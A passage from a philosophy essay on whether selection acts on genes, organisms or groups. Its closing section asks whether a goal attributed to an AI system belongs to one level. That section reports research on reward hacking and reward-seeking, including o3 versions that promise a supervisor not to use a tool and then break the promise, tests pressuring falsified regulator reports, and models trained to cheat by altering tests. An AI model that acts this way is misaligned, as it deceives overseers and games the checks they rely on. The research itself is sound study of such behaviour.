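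The possibility of using wax also separates Wilson's view from Waters's. Both hold that there is sometimes no fact about which level selection is acting on. For Waters, this is because the two descriptions are related like a circle's circumference and diameter, so no experiment could separate them. Wilson thinks the descriptions can differ in content, and that the connection between them lies in the biology and varies in degree. Where the connection is very tight, he finds model pluralism appealing. Where it is loose, he thinks unit pluralism gives a good approximation of what each level contributes. Biologists would have to find out how tight the connection is in each species.

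## Whether one can be a realist and a pluralist about the same case

If no experiment can distinguish between two descriptions of a selection process, a pluralist will want to accept both. Boucher argues that anyone who accepts both has to stop being a realist about what selection acted on.

### Boucher's argument

A multilevel theorist says that the groups with 20 and 80 altruists are interactors and selection acted on them as well as on their members. An individualist says that only the organisms are interactors and that a group is part of each member's environment. Boucher lists five ways such accounts differ: the level at which selection acts, which entities are interactors, which have fitness, whose benefit explains why the trait spread, and which have adaptations.

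If there is a fact about any of these, Boucher argued in 2020, at least one account is wrong about it. A model pluralist thinks that neither account is wrong, and so has to deny that there is a fact. Conversely, someone as sure as Gould was that selection acts at definite levels can conclude that the two accounts aren't equally correct. Boucher argued only that realism and model pluralism are incompatible, and didn't say which to choose.

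He also distinguishes two ways of giving up realism. An anti-realist can hold that statements like "selection acted on the groups" are useful but false, or that they are neither true nor false. A biologist who thinks she knows why altruism spread would be uncomfortable saying either.

### Pluralists in name only

Sober and David Sloan Wilson seem to be a counterexample, because they argue that there are facts about group selection and also call themselves pluralists about perspectives. In *Unto Others* they write that the gene's-eye view, kin selection and group selection are different ways of looking at the same world. They think a perspective is worth having if it leads to new insights, even if the other perspectives can account for them afterwards.

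We would therefore expect them to accept the best individualist model of altruism as equal to their own, but they don't. Boucher calls their position "pluralism in name only" because they accept the model as a way of representing group selection, or at least its results, but not as an account in which selection acted on individuals *instead* of groups.

Dawkins, one of Sober and Wilson's opponents, treats groups as vehicles that genes may build for their own advantage, so for him group selection is one form of gene selection. Each side accepts the other's description as a version of its own, and the formulas for translating between the two descriptions don't show which is a version of the other. Sober and Wilson also cite many biologists and philosophers who they think now agree with them. Boucher points out that these include Dugatkin and Reeve, who deny that there is any fact about whether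 such groups are interactors.

Sober can answer that realism about levels is compatible with many true explanations of one event. If a lorry skids off a bend, a police officer may blame its speed and an engineer may blame the worn road surface, and both can be right. Similarly, altruism spread both because groups with more altruists had more offspring and because most altruists had altruistic companions. Sober can accept the second explanation as true, not just useful for prediction, while still holding that group selection took place.

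This answer protects his realism, but it makes him a monist who thinks that the one correct account includes several levels. Boucher is then right about the label, although there is nothing wrong with the view. Sober is also claiming much less than Waters, as the lorry example shows. Speed and a worn surface are different causes, whereas Waters says that models that place selection at different levels can both be true of the *same* causes.

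### Whether the argument reaches Waters

Boucher lists Waters among the anti-realists without examining his view at length. In *Supplementary Material for Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, Bourrat counts Waters as a conventionalist. Bourrat prefers "conventionalist" to "pluralist" because he thinks only the conventions for describing the process change.

But Boucher's argument needs the two models to contradict each other. "The passenger is moving at 100 kilometres per hour" and "the passenger is sitting still" seem contradictory until we add "relative to the track" to the first and "relative to the train" to the second. Then both are true, and a realist about motion can accept both.

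Waters's claims about sickle-cell selection have the same form. Selection acts on pairs of alleles if we count everything outside the pair as environment, and on single alleles if we count everything outside the single allele as environment. A biologist's interests may influence where she draws the line, but they don't affect which children die.

This approach would reconcile any two theories if it had no further conditions. An astrologer could say that her predictions are true relative to astrology. In the train example, unlike in astrology, a rule connects the two speeds (subtract the speed of the train), and we could be wrong about either of them. Both conditions also hold in the sickle-cell case. The three genotype fitnesses convert into the four allele fitnesses, and both models would be wrong if AS children died of malaria as often as AA children.

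Realism and pluralism look harder to reconcile in cases of group selection. As Boucher presents the dispute, one side says that altruism evolved because it benefited groups, and the other says that it evolved because it benefited individuals. "Benefited individuals" could mean that helping benefits the helper, which is false in both models because each altruist loses one offspring by helping. It could also mean that most altruists received more help than most selfish organisms did, which is true in both. Altruism also benefits groups in both models, because each extra altruist adds four offspring to its group's total.

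The contradiction returns only if the individualist adds that organisms are the only interactors, however we divide things from their environments. Boucher treats this addition as part of the model, but Waters can leave it out.

He is still a realist about causal relations. There are still facts about whether S protects children from malaria, how much an altruist's help is worth and whether groups die out. But he gives up the idea that an allele or group has the property of being selected on its own. On his view, being selected is more like being upstream, which a town can only be in relation to some other place. Gould would have regarded this as a surrender, because he thought the dispute was about a fact, the level at which selection acts.

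So if "realism" means that there is one true level in each case, Boucher is right that a pluralist can't be a realist. If it means that statements about what caused a selective change are true or false independently of our interests, Waters can be both. Neither kind of anti-realism that Boucher describes fits him. "A copy of S does better than a copy of A when the other copy is an A" is true where malaria is common, so it is neither a useful falsehood nor a statement without a truth value.

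Others have tried to separate pluralism from the anti-realism that Sterelny and Kitcher attached to it. *Pluralism, Antirealism, and the Units of Selection* finds serious problems in that combination and argues that correctly diagnosing them makes a better position possible.

A monist could still reply that the full list of relative facts is itself the one correct account. Perhaps it is, but this is a very thin monism. Monists wanted to know which line to draw, and the list specifies only what selection acts on under each way of drawing it.

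### The interactor stance

Sterelny and Griffiths combined realism and pluralism differently, by applying them to different cases. They think it is a fact that organisms are interactors, and that the same is probably true of ant colonies and termite nests, which are so closely integrated that biologists sometimes call them superorganisms. For looser groups, such as beaver families, baboon troops and coalitions of chimpanzees, a biologist may take what they call the "interactor stance" or not. The name comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it. A biologist can treat a baboon troop as an interactor if that is useful, but it is just as legitimate to treat it as a collection of interactors.

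They argue that there is often no clear boundary between an adapted unit and its surroundings, so biologists can move the boundary as they like. They say that a baboon troop has no determinate phenotype, meaning no definite set of traits of its own. Sterelny had also argued in 1996 that a superorganism's fitness can vary independently of the fitness of the organisms in it.

This division roughly matches one that biologists draw between two kinds of multilevel selection, MLS1 and MLS2. In MLS1, a group's fitness is the number of organisms it produces, and in MLS2 it is the number of groups it founds. These are Okasha's two meanings of "group fitness". Suppose that one of two equally large ant colonies produces 10,000 ants and one new colony, while the other produces 6,000 ants and three new colonies. The first is fitter in the MLS1 sense and the second in the MLS2 sense. The two groups of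 altruists are a case of MLS1, because they dissolve without founding new groups. According to Boucher, Okasha thinks biologists can redescribe selection in terms of individuals only in MLS1 cases.

These may not be different kinds of process. Bourrat argues in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (2023) that, given certain assumptions, the version of the Price equation for MLS2 contains the version for MLS1. If he is right, the difference between counting colonies and counting ants is a poor basis for separating fact from convention.

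Boucher thinks the mixed view is unstable wherever one draws the line. If it is a fact that ant colonies are interactors, then presumably there is also a fact about whether baboon troops are. If they are, the group selectionist is right about them, and if they aren't, the individualist is. We can't rescue the view by saying that troops aren't really interactors but that biologists can treat them as if they were, because that would make the individualist right. The argument from boundaries also favours the individualist. If baboons have a determinate phenotype but troops don't, that is a reason to take the baboon-level description literally and treat the troop-level one as a convenient fiction.

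This last point counts strongly against Sterelny and Griffiths's argument. Boucher also objects more generally to being a realist about some cases and a pluralist about others in the same domain. He compares it to saying that electrons really exist but that there is no fact about whether protons do.

Physics offers a better comparison, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to get from the Earth to the Moon. Suppose a lamp flashes on the Earth and, two seconds later by our clocks, another flashes on the Moon. All observers will agree about which flashed first, however they are moving. If the gap is only one second, observers who move fast enough in the right direction will find the order reversed, and under special relativity we have no reason to prefer our order to theirs. So some pairs of events have an absolute order, while others have an order only relative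 to an observer's motion.

Physicists can accept this because they have an exact rule for telling the two kinds of pair apart, which is whether light could have travelled from one event to the other in time. So the mixed view is coherent, but it needs a similar rule. Sterelny and Griffiths mainly offer the observation that ant colonies are more cohesive than baboon troops.

### Interactors by degrees

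Since cohesion comes in degrees, perhaps being an interactor does too. A deer would clearly be one, the set of all deer born on a Tuesday clearly wouldn't, and a baboon troop would be somewhere in between. There are borderline cases among organisms as well. The Portuguese man o' war, a siphonophore, looks like a jellyfish but consists of many attached parts, each of which resembles a separate animal. Gould thought it was an objective fact that siphonophores are intermediate between organisms and colonies.

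Boucher replies that allowing for intermediate cases is a form of realism, not pluralism. If a troop is halfway between being an interactor and not being one, it is halfway whichever model a biologist uses. A pluralist says instead that the troop is fully an interactor in one good model and not an interactor at all in another. Boucher seems to be right, so appealing to intermediate cases can't save the mixed view as Sterelny and Griffiths present it.

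He also argues that we couldn't establish that a troop is a borderline interactor, because we identify interactors only by using some model of selection. That goes too far, because Hull defined interactors partly by their cohesion, and a biologist can investigate how cohesive a troop is before choosing a model. She could, for example, remove one baboon and record how the rest of the troop and neighbouring troops do.

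Boucher's better point is that "interactor" can also mean something that selection has acted on, and it is hard to see what it would mean for selection to have halfway acted on a troop. He adds that interactors are widely thought to be individuals, that is, single things and not mere collections, so a borderline interactor would have to be a borderline thing. Prieto, in *Individuality and Selection Redux*, challenges the assumption that something must be an individual to be a unit of selection. Without that assumption, a troop could be a borderline individual and still have a definite role in selection.

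In *An argument for global realism about the units of selection*, Boucher (2023) argues that there is always, or nearly always, a fact about the level at which selection acts. He first identifies conditions that are sufficient for irreducible selection at a particular level and argues that some cases in nature meet them, which would refute the view that the level is always a matter of convention. He then rejects the mixed view, on which the level is a matter of fact in some cases and of convention in others, partly because it makes the metaphysics of selection too disunified.

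Boucher therefore agrees with Sober that there is a fact about the level at which selection acts, but disagrees about what it is. He thinks that in MLS1 cases, including the standard model of altruism, selection acts on individuals. His reasons are that a group's fitness reduces to that of its members, that the groups don't reproduce, and that the model doesn't need them. All three are true of the groups with 20 and 80 altruists. But Waters could accept them too, because being able to leave groups out of a description doesn't show that a description that includes them is false.

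Boucher's qualifier "nearly always" allows for exceptions. If even a few cases lack a fact of the matter, his own view is slightly disunified, and he needs a rule for identifying them, just as Sterelny and Griffiths do.

### Functional units

Bourrat (2021) is a realist about levels of selection and uses the idea of a functional unit as a rule for identifying the genuine ones.

He begins from the worry that the usual mathematics applies to almost anything. Bourrat notes that the Price equation works even for half-organisms. Suppose we divide every deer in a herd, on paper, into left and right halves. The left halves of fast deer survive more often than those of slow deer, so the equation will show selection among left halves. Nobody thinks that left halves are a level of selection, but if levels are purely a matter of convention, it is hard to say why they aren't. It would also be strange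 to say that the first many-celled animals, which evolved from groups of single cells, became organisms only because biologists chose to describe them that way.

His test has two parts. The first, as in the woodlice example, compares a trait measured in each member alone with the same trait measured in the intact group. If the two figures are equal, the group is only an aggregate and selection can't act on it through that trait. The second part compares groups whose members have the same values when measured separately. If the groups are functional units, they will all have the same value as groups, whatever lives next to them. If their group values differ, we have drawn the boundaries in the wrong place or there are no groups.

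The table adapts his illustration. In each row, the members' average is 2 when we measure them separately.

| Value in the intact group | Value in a second group with the same kinds of member | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | An aggregate |
| 4 | 5 | The members interact, but the boundaries are wrong |
| 4 | 4 | A functional unit |

Bacteria that live together in a slimy layer, called a biofilm, can resist antibiotics by producing a material that surrounds them. A patch of biofilm passes the first part of the test, since a single cell is much less resistant on its own. But suppose each cell protects whichever cells are nearby. Then a patch we mark out under a microscope will resist better if the cells around it produce more of the material, so it fails the second part. The left half of a deer fails for a similar reason, since it is more likely to be eaten if the right half has a broken leg.

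Many cells can't live alone, so biologists sometimes have to use a substitute. The volvocines, a family of green algae, include both single-celled species and species with thousands of cells, so biologists can compare the cells of the larger species with their single-celled relatives.

The test has a surprising implication for loose groups. In the ring of 200 plants, three altruists in a row would have 27 offspring in total if each grew alone. Together they have 42 if the plants on either side are altruists and 37 if those plants are selfish, so the three aren't a functional unit. The members of the group with 80 altruists would have 920 offspring if each lived alone, but together they have 1,320, whatever happens in the other group. That group therefore passes, at least if the trait we measure is the number of offspring, even though it lasts for only one generation and has none of the organization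 of an ant colony.

Sterelny and Griffiths therefore drew the line in the wrong place. A baboon troop could be a functional unit if its members affected only one another, while an ant colony might not be one if it regularly exchanged food or workers with its neighbours.

The result also depends on the trait. If we measure altruism instead of offspring, the second group scores 80% whether we test its members separately or together, so its score is only an aggregate. Bourrat's preference for dividing traits would therefore make the spread of altruism a case of individual selection. Each result is a fact about the trait measured, but the trait we use to decide whether there was "group selection" seems to be another choice.

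Real groups also leak some of their altruists' help to other groups. Suppose that 10% of each altruist's help reaches the other group. A group with 80 altruists will then have 1,290 offspring if the other group has 20 altruists and 1,320 if it has 80, so strictly speaking the group fails the test. If we apply the test this strictly, there may be hardly any functional units in nature, and if we allow some leakage, being a functional unit becomes a matter of degree.

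Model pluralism can be true even if a group passes Bourrat's test perfectly. Bourrat accepts that biologists can always redescribe selection in terms of a group's members, and he assumes the two descriptions contain the same information. His test establishes which groupings are biologically real. An individualist can also use that result to identify where the surroundings that matter to each organism end. So we could be realists about the boundaries of groups and still think there are two correct ways to describe the selection inside them.

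### Disagreement about adaptations

The last of the five differences on Boucher's list, about which entities have adaptations, needs separate treatment because an entity can be an interactor without having any adaptations. Clarke argues in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality* that people can accept equivalent mathematics and still disagree about adaptations. She compares Sober and Wilson with the biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, who use the theory of inclusive fitness, which combines an organism's effects on its own reproduction with its effects on the reproduction of its relatives. Both pairs accept that selection can act on groups and are willing to use the Price equation to separate selection between groups from selection within them. They also agree that a group can't have an adaptation unless there has been selection between groups, but they disagree about what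 else is required.

| | Sober and Wilson | Gardner and Grafen |
|---|---|---|
| When is a trait a group adaptation? | When selection between groups is more than half of the total | When there is no selection within groups, or a negligible amount |
| Are mechanisms that suppress conflict within a group adaptations of the group? | They can be | No, they have to exist first |
| Can a group have adaptations without being an organism? | Yes | No |

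For the two groups of altruists, the Price equation gave +0.030 for selection between groups and −0.014 for selection within them. If we ignore the signs, selection between groups is about 68% of the total. Sober and Wilson therefore count altruism as a group adaptation, but Gardner and Grafen do not.

Clarke explains why each pair chose its threshold. Gardner and Grafen think that all of an organism's adaptations serve a single purpose, maximising its inclusive fitness. They think a group can evolve this kind of unity only if its members don't compete with one another, either because they are genetically identical or because something suppresses competition. Sober and Wilson want to be able to say that adaptations at different levels conflict, as they do when a trait is good for the group and bad for its bearer.

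Sober and Wilson have accused Gardner and Grafen of a logical mistake, and Gardner and Grafen have accused them of one too. Sober and Wilson say that Gardner and Grafen contradict themselves by attributing every adaptation to the individual organism while also allowing some groups to have adaptations. Clarke replies that the contradiction disappears if "individual selection" means selection across the whole population in the first claim and selection within groups in the second, although Gardner and Grafen don't say that they use the term in two senses.

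The other accusation is about policing. In some insect colonies, workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, which reduces competition within the colony. Gardner and Grafen find it paradoxical to call policing a group adaptation, because they think a group can't have adaptations until it has policing. But the paradox follows only from their definition of group adaptation. For Sober and Wilson, policing is a group adaptation if selection between groups was the stronger force when it evolved.

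Policing also raises the empirical question of whether it evolved in a particular species by selection between colonies or within them. If eating eggs puts a worker at a disadvantage compared with others in her colony, it has to spread by selection between colonies. But workers are often more closely related to the queen's offspring than to other workers' offspring, and Clarke points out that egg-eating could then evolve by kin selection within the colony.

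Clarke concludes that no fact can settle whether adaptations at different levels may serve different purposes. Once we choose an answer, though, we have to accept the other claims that go with it. Sober and Wilson's answer, for instance, commits them to many more adaptations than Gardner and Grafen's does. Clarke also thinks that nobody can test Gardner and Grafen's prediction that complex design appears only where conflict within the unit is absent or negligible, because "design" and "negligible" are too vague.

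This gives Boucher part of what he wanted. Two workable views give opposite answers about whether altruism is a group adaptation, and if Clarke is right, neither answer is uniquely correct. But the disagreement doesn't extend to the causes. Both pairs can accept that altruists become less common within each group but more common overall, just as two countries that set the age of adulthood at 18 and 21 can agree about how old someone is.

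Clarke also thinks there are limits to when we can change perspective. When there is no selection within a group, we can treat the group as a single organism, just as we count a pig once and ignore the millions of cells in it. We can't do this with the altruists. If we treated each group as an organism whose offspring all resembled it, we would predict that 20% of the first group's 1,080 offspring and 80% of the second group's 1,320 would be altruists, or 53% of the next generation. The correct figure is 51.6%, because selfish organisms increase their share within both groups.

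## Whether a goal attributed to an AI system must belong to one level

People who study artificial intelligence face a similar question about goals. A goal attribution is a claim that a system acts as it does because it pursues a certain outcome. Suppose a coding assistant can't fix a program, so it edits the test the program keeps failing. One engineer says the assistant was trying to get a high score. Another attributes the edit to a part of its network that becomes active whenever there is a test to pass. Both engineers would predict the same behavior next time, so we can ask, as we did about the deer, whether both can be right about the cause.

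Most of the relevant research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a network with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which determine what text it produces in response to its input.

### How training selects

Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and an automated grader scores each one. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nothing reproduces, but some kinds of output become more common because of how they score.

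Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation describes this process. The population is the set of answers a model might give, and an answer's relative fitness is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in a trait's average is then the covariance between the trait and this ratio, as it was for altruists. The full equation has a second term for cases where an answer's trait changes during the update. That term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because a polite answer stays polite whichever version of the model wrote it.

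In the made-up example below, an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and that of every wrong answer by 0.8. The grader ignores tone.

| Kind of answer | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 30% | 36% |
| Correct and curt | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong and polite | 20% | 16% |
| Wrong and curt | 30% | 24% |

Polite answers rise from 50% to 52%, and the covariance is 0.02. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* polite answers but selection *for* correct ones. Soubki and colleagues simulated a similar case with 512 questions and 16 possible answers per question. A hidden quality score determined an answer's chance of reward, and the trait they tracked had no effect on that chance. The trait still spread when it was correlated with high quality, and became rarer when it was correlated with low quality.

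They next trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and an answer suggested by "another person". The grader rewarded correct answers regardless of the suggestion. When suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every *wrong* suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, they had almost no effect on the model by the end of training.

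Soubki and colleagues call any trait that spreads in this way a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it. But an untargeted trait can still affect reward. A model that is bad at arithmetic can get 90% of its answers right by copying suggestions that are right 90% of the time. Copying then earned the reward, and training selected for it, even though the grader never checked for it. Their opening example, the long tails of male widowbirds, has the same problem. They say the tails go along with fitness without causing it, but in the experiment they cite, males had more success in mating after a researcher glued extra feathers to their tails. Their other example is better, since foxes selected only for tameness also developed floppy ears.

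They fairly describe the equation as an "accounting mechanism". They also used it to follow 15 patterns of activity inside a model as it learned to solve word problems, and the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. But they had frozen the part of the network where they measured these patterns, so training didn't change a pattern's strength in any given answer. A pattern could become more common only if the model gave more of the answers that went with it. So even a correct account of what is spreading inside a network may only record changes that happened elsewhere.

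### Three claims about one goal

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach that is usually the sea, and the hatchlings that reached it were the ones that survived. Selection favoured crawling towards the light because it led to the sea, but a hatchling today crawls in response to the light. Saying that it is trying to reach the sea predicts its path very well, except where the lights of a hotel behind the beach draw it inland.

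People who say that an AI system "wants" something often don't make clear whether they are describing what selection favoured in the past, what produces the system's behaviour now, or only which goal gives the best predictions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end of every game level, the two goals would produce the same behaviour. Training selected for getting the coin, in the sense that getting it caused the reward, but it also selected for running right, since that was how the agent got the coin. We therefore can't tell from what earned the reward where the agent will go when someone moves the coin.

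Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 task sequences and tested them in over 250 environments unlike their training environments. They note that agents often pursue unintended goals in unfamiliar environments, and that nobody yet has a principled way to predict these goals from an agent's training.

### What has the goal

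Even after we decide which kind of claim we are making, we need to say what the goal belongs to. The most obvious candidate is the trained model, the whole network with its parameters fixed, but it could also be a component of that network. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, used automated monitors to detect when a model in training cheated on its tasks. They sent whatever the model learned from those attempts to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In small models, this could prevent the cheating, including kinds that the monitors had missed. The deleted parameters clearly affected the model's behaviour, but saying that they had a goal is a further step, because a part can be necessary for a behaviour without having a goal of its own.

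A goal can also belong to a character. If someone asks a chatbot to write as a detective, the detective wants to find the killer, but nobody would expect that goal to affect how the model answers a question about tax. The helpful assistant that most users talk to may be another such character. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean high-level features that a network uses to simulate such characters, and explicitly excludes felt desires.

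The largest candidate is the agent, which here means a model together with the software that supplies its instructions, tools and a record of what has happened so far. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues study whether such agents keep to the goals people give them, because even a well-specified goal may shift gradually when an agent works for a long time without supervision.

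| Candidate | Example of a claim | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Component | These parameters produce the cheating | Delete them |
| Trained model | The model seeks its grader's approval | Change what it believes about the grader |
| Character | The detective wants to find the killer | Ask for the same scene with a corrupt detective |
| Agent | The booking agent is looking for the cheapest flight | Rewrite its instructions |

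Components are parts of models, and models are parts of agents, so these candidates are nested much like alleles, organisms and groups. Characters fit less neatly, because a detective that a model plays isn't part of the network in the way that an allele is part of a deer, and one model can play thousands of characters.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance lets us predict a system's behaviour without looking inside it. We could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by calculating what its circuits will do or by studying its program. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what a player with that aim would do. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way.

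According to interpretationism, a system has a desire if crediting it with that desire is part of the best overall explanation of its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots in "What Does ChatGPT Want?".

The alternative is to treat a chatbot's apparent goals as second-hand. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the idea that language models pass on information as photocopiers and printing presses do. Even a sentence that nobody has written before can inherit its meaning from what people wrote. They then consider the difficulty that models seem able to invent names for new things and use them to refer, which a librarian can do but a library can't. This ability would be easier to explain if models had beliefs and intentions, and an interpretationist can accept that they do without first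 finding the intentions in the network.

Others think we should look for them there as well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Interpretationism makes pluralism about levels easy. If assuming that the detective wants to find the killer predicts the next paragraph, and assuming that the booking agent wants a cheap flight predicts the next search, then there are desires at both levels. But interpretationism doesn't help much when two goals predict the same behaviour equally well, which happens very often with AI systems.

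### Many goals for the same behaviour

A model that has written working code every time anyone asked it to might aim to help the user, to pass whatever tests a grader might run, or to avoid giving its developers a reason to retrain it. Each of these goals correctly predicts the whole record, so the bookkeeping problem arises here too.

The list of candidates gets longer when we specify the goals more exactly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a system that wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the task it is working on now. It argues that several nearby motivations are at least as plausible and pose different risks. For example, in a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined the reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 recalls that many people thought it was seeking reward on the episode.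 The researcher thinks the right conclusion was "we can't tell what it is".

In "Discovering Agents" (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried to define goals causally. They proposed, roughly, that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If we move the coin in the video game to the left and leave the trained network alone, the network keeps running right, so it doesn't adapt. If we let training continue, it will learn to go left. By this definition, the system that pursues the coin is the network together with its training process, a larger system than the network that plays the game.

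"Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, develops a measure of how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. We can use this measure to show that a system is more goal-directed than chance. But if we apply it only to game levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand wall get the same score. To distinguish them, we also have to test the system with the coin somewhere else.

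### Separating two goals by changing beliefs

Changing what a language model believes is the equivalent of moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to distinguish doing what users or developers intend from doing what the grader rewards. The two normally lead to the same behaviour because a good grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

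Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but a model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

The researchers could also have told the model in its instructions that the grader and the users disagreed. But some models recognized this as a test. In one example, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward this, so behaviour that looked loyal to the users was evidence that the model was trying to please graders.

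Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles, memos, academic papers and other documents, all set in a world where two parties had opposite preferences. In some of these worlds, OpenAI's grader preferred programmers to build Python lists with "list comprehensions", while users preferred "for-loops", another way of doing the same thing. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. They then trained a second copy of the same model on documents that reversed the preferences, gave both copies the same tasks, and measured the difference in how they wrote code.

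The documents described only what each party preferred and never how AI models behaved, because a model might have copied that behaviour. The researchers included two parties because, with only one party's preference in the documents, they couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. In an earlier experiment that failed for this reason, they had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions.

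They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. For instance, the model trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed. In three other kinds of task, the method showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame this on weak training rather than the method, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means the check was not a complete success.

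The main experiment used four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers tested three harmless features of coding style with every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They included EU law because they expected it to matter least. Testing each combination with the preferences in both directions required 36 retrained copies of each version. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whichever party was on the other side. This increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two. Preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

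They then replaced coding style with more serious behavior. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its work without that tool. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
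|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. In one transcript from the first test, the late version recalled that the leadership treats lying as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would fail it for not finishing, and decided to make the promise and break it.

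The 87% rate is close to the late version's rate of promise-breaking before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, as we would expect if it already assumed this. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect this is because so much of the documents is about honesty.

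Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. The original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader's preference about comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat favoured it by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average rose from 2 points to 15.

These results count strongly against the idea that the late version of o3 simply does what its developers intend. If it did, it would have broken the promise more often when it thought that the leadership wanted the task finished, but it broke the promise far less often. Each pair of copies differed in what they believed about *both* parties, so the 78-point difference shows that the grader had more influence than the leadership, but the leadership may still have had some. By Woodward's definition, the researchers didn't intervene on beliefs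 about the grader alone, and what happened with EU law gave them a good reason not to.

It's also unclear how far the result generalizes, because it comes from one training run and from copies that the documents may have altered in other ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to use the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't replicate. Perhaps this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had already warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to make their own documents work.

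### Why reward-seeking might spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the trend in o3. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

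An example shows why this might be so. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training, divided equally among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind of task can be rewarded in 100 rounds, whereas a habit of working out what the grader wants can be rewarded in all 1,000. With 500 kinds of task, each trick can be rewarded in only two rounds, but the habit can still be rewarded in all 1,000.

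*Physics of RL* explored the same hypothesis with an earlier toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training even if the system seldom reasons about reward at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

The argument is plausible, but it also applies to doing what users intend, which works for many kinds of task and earns just as much reward wherever the grader is accurate. A variety of tasks should favour pursuing what the grader rewards over what users intend only if some tasks reward something users don't want, or if what the grader rewards is easier for a model to work out. The argument is also about what training selects for, so, as with the turtles, we would still need an experiment like the one on o3 to find out what drives a particular model now.

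### Rival goals and compatible goals

Waters treats colour and size as rival explanations of what Sober's toy does, but circumference and diameter as compatible explanations, because no intervention can separate them. We can apply the same distinction to goals, although neither Waters nor Højmark and colleagues do, and doing so goes beyond what the experiments established.

Like colour and size, pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intend are competing explanations. Both are proposed goals of the trained model, and they predict different behaviour when the model believes that the grader and the developers disagree. At most one of them can fully explain what the model does in a given task. The model might give some weight to each, for example by mostly following the grader, but that is a third hypothesis that competes with the other two.

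Goals attributed at different levels can describe the same facts, as a circle's circumference and diameter both give its size. Suppose a travel company instructs an agent to find the cheapest flight. One engineer says, "The agent is looking for the cheapest flight." Another says, "The model, given these instructions, picks the cheapest flight it can find." If the company changes the instructions to ask for the fastest flight, both engineers will expect the agent to choose differently. If it installs a model that ignores instructions, both will expect the bookings to go wrong. The first engineer treats the instructions as part of the thing that has the goal, and the second treats them as part of the model's surroundings. Waters treats the second allele in a child in the same two ways, as part of the thing under selection or as part of the first allele's surroundings.

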